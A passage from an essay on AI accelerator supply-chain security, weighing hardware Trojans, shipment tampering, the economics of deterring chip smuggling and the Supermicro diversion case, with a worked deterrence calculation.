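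The modern equivalent would be a hardware Trojan in an accelerator, or a factory that keeps copies of the private keys it fuses into chips. Neither would show up in a shipping record or an attestation report. Comparing sample chips with the layout file helps only if the state has compromised the foundry but not the designer.

States can also tamper with goods in transit. A 2010 US National Security Agency document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the boxes on to their buyers. Safeguards work better in this case because the factory is honest. Comparing the parts with a signed list, checking the firmware and opening a few machines each have some chance of exposing the change.

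The remaining defences against a hostile factory mostly limit the damage. A buyer can run the same calculation on chips from different makers and compare the results, which may reveal a Trojan that alters answers but not one that leaks secrets. Keeping the machines off the internet makes leaking harder. Both defences are expensive at the scale of a large data centre, and there seems to be no public case of a state tampering with an AI accelerator, so most buyers will probably accept the risk.

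### Does tracing have to be perfect?

Supporters of tracing can reply that it only needs to make cheating expensive and leave evidence that leads to a conviction, even if it does not stop everyone.

A simple calculation shows when this should work. Suppose a smuggler gains G if a shipment gets through, loses L in fines and seized goods if it doesn't, and spends C on concealment either way. If the chance of getting caught is p, the expected profit is (1 − p)G − pL − C. This is negative when:

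p > (G − C) ÷ (G + L)

In an invented example, a smuggler gains $20 million by succeeding, loses $60 million if caught, and spends $4 million on concealment either way. Smuggling becomes unprofitable once the chance of getting caught exceeds 20%. If better checks raise the cost of concealment to $12 million, that threshold falls to 10%. So a check that often fails can still deter a smuggler motivated by money.

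The Supermicro case gives this argument some support. If the allegations are true, the group needed thousands of replicas, a warehouse, false leases, several brokers and at least one cooperative auditor. It also left camera footage, messages and false documents that prosecutors can now use. Sun has pleaded guilty, and the most serious original charge carries up to 20 years in prison. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the case "a major success" for federal law enforcement.

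But the first charges came after about $2.5 billion worth of servers had passed through Company-1, and a conviction would not recover them. The replicas probably cost a tiny fraction of what the servers were worth. Chang and Shao remain out of reach. The threat of prosecution has not ended the trade either, if recent charges are accurate. Constantin notes that in early October US prosecutors accused a California man of sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Nobody knows how many schemes went undetected, so nobody can tell from court cases what share of smugglers get caught.

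According to CRN, Nvidia argues that diversion is a "losing proposition" partly because the company doesn't service or support diverted systems. This surely lowers the systems' value, but GamersNexus's visits to repair shops in China suggest that owners can get some of that help elsewhere.

Deterrence also depends on what the opponent wants. If a state values the same shipment at $200 million, the threshold in the example rises from 20% to about 75%. A state that wants to plant a Trojan may not care about fines. It may still fear exposure, which would ruin the operation and damage its chip industry's reputation, but Crypto AG's owners ran that risk for decades. One successful act of tampering can also do more harm than catching many other attempts prevents, so a moderate chance of detection is less reassuring for tampering than for counterfeits or smuggling.

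Stronger checks would deter smugglers more effectively by making convincing fakes harder to produce. If an inspector checks only labels, a labeled empty metal case can pass as a server. If the inspector instead picks 30 servers at random and has their GPUs sign a fresh number on the spot, a smuggler who wants even a 50% chance of passing must keep about 97.7% of the real servers in the warehouse. Out of 10,000 servers, the smuggler could divert about 230.
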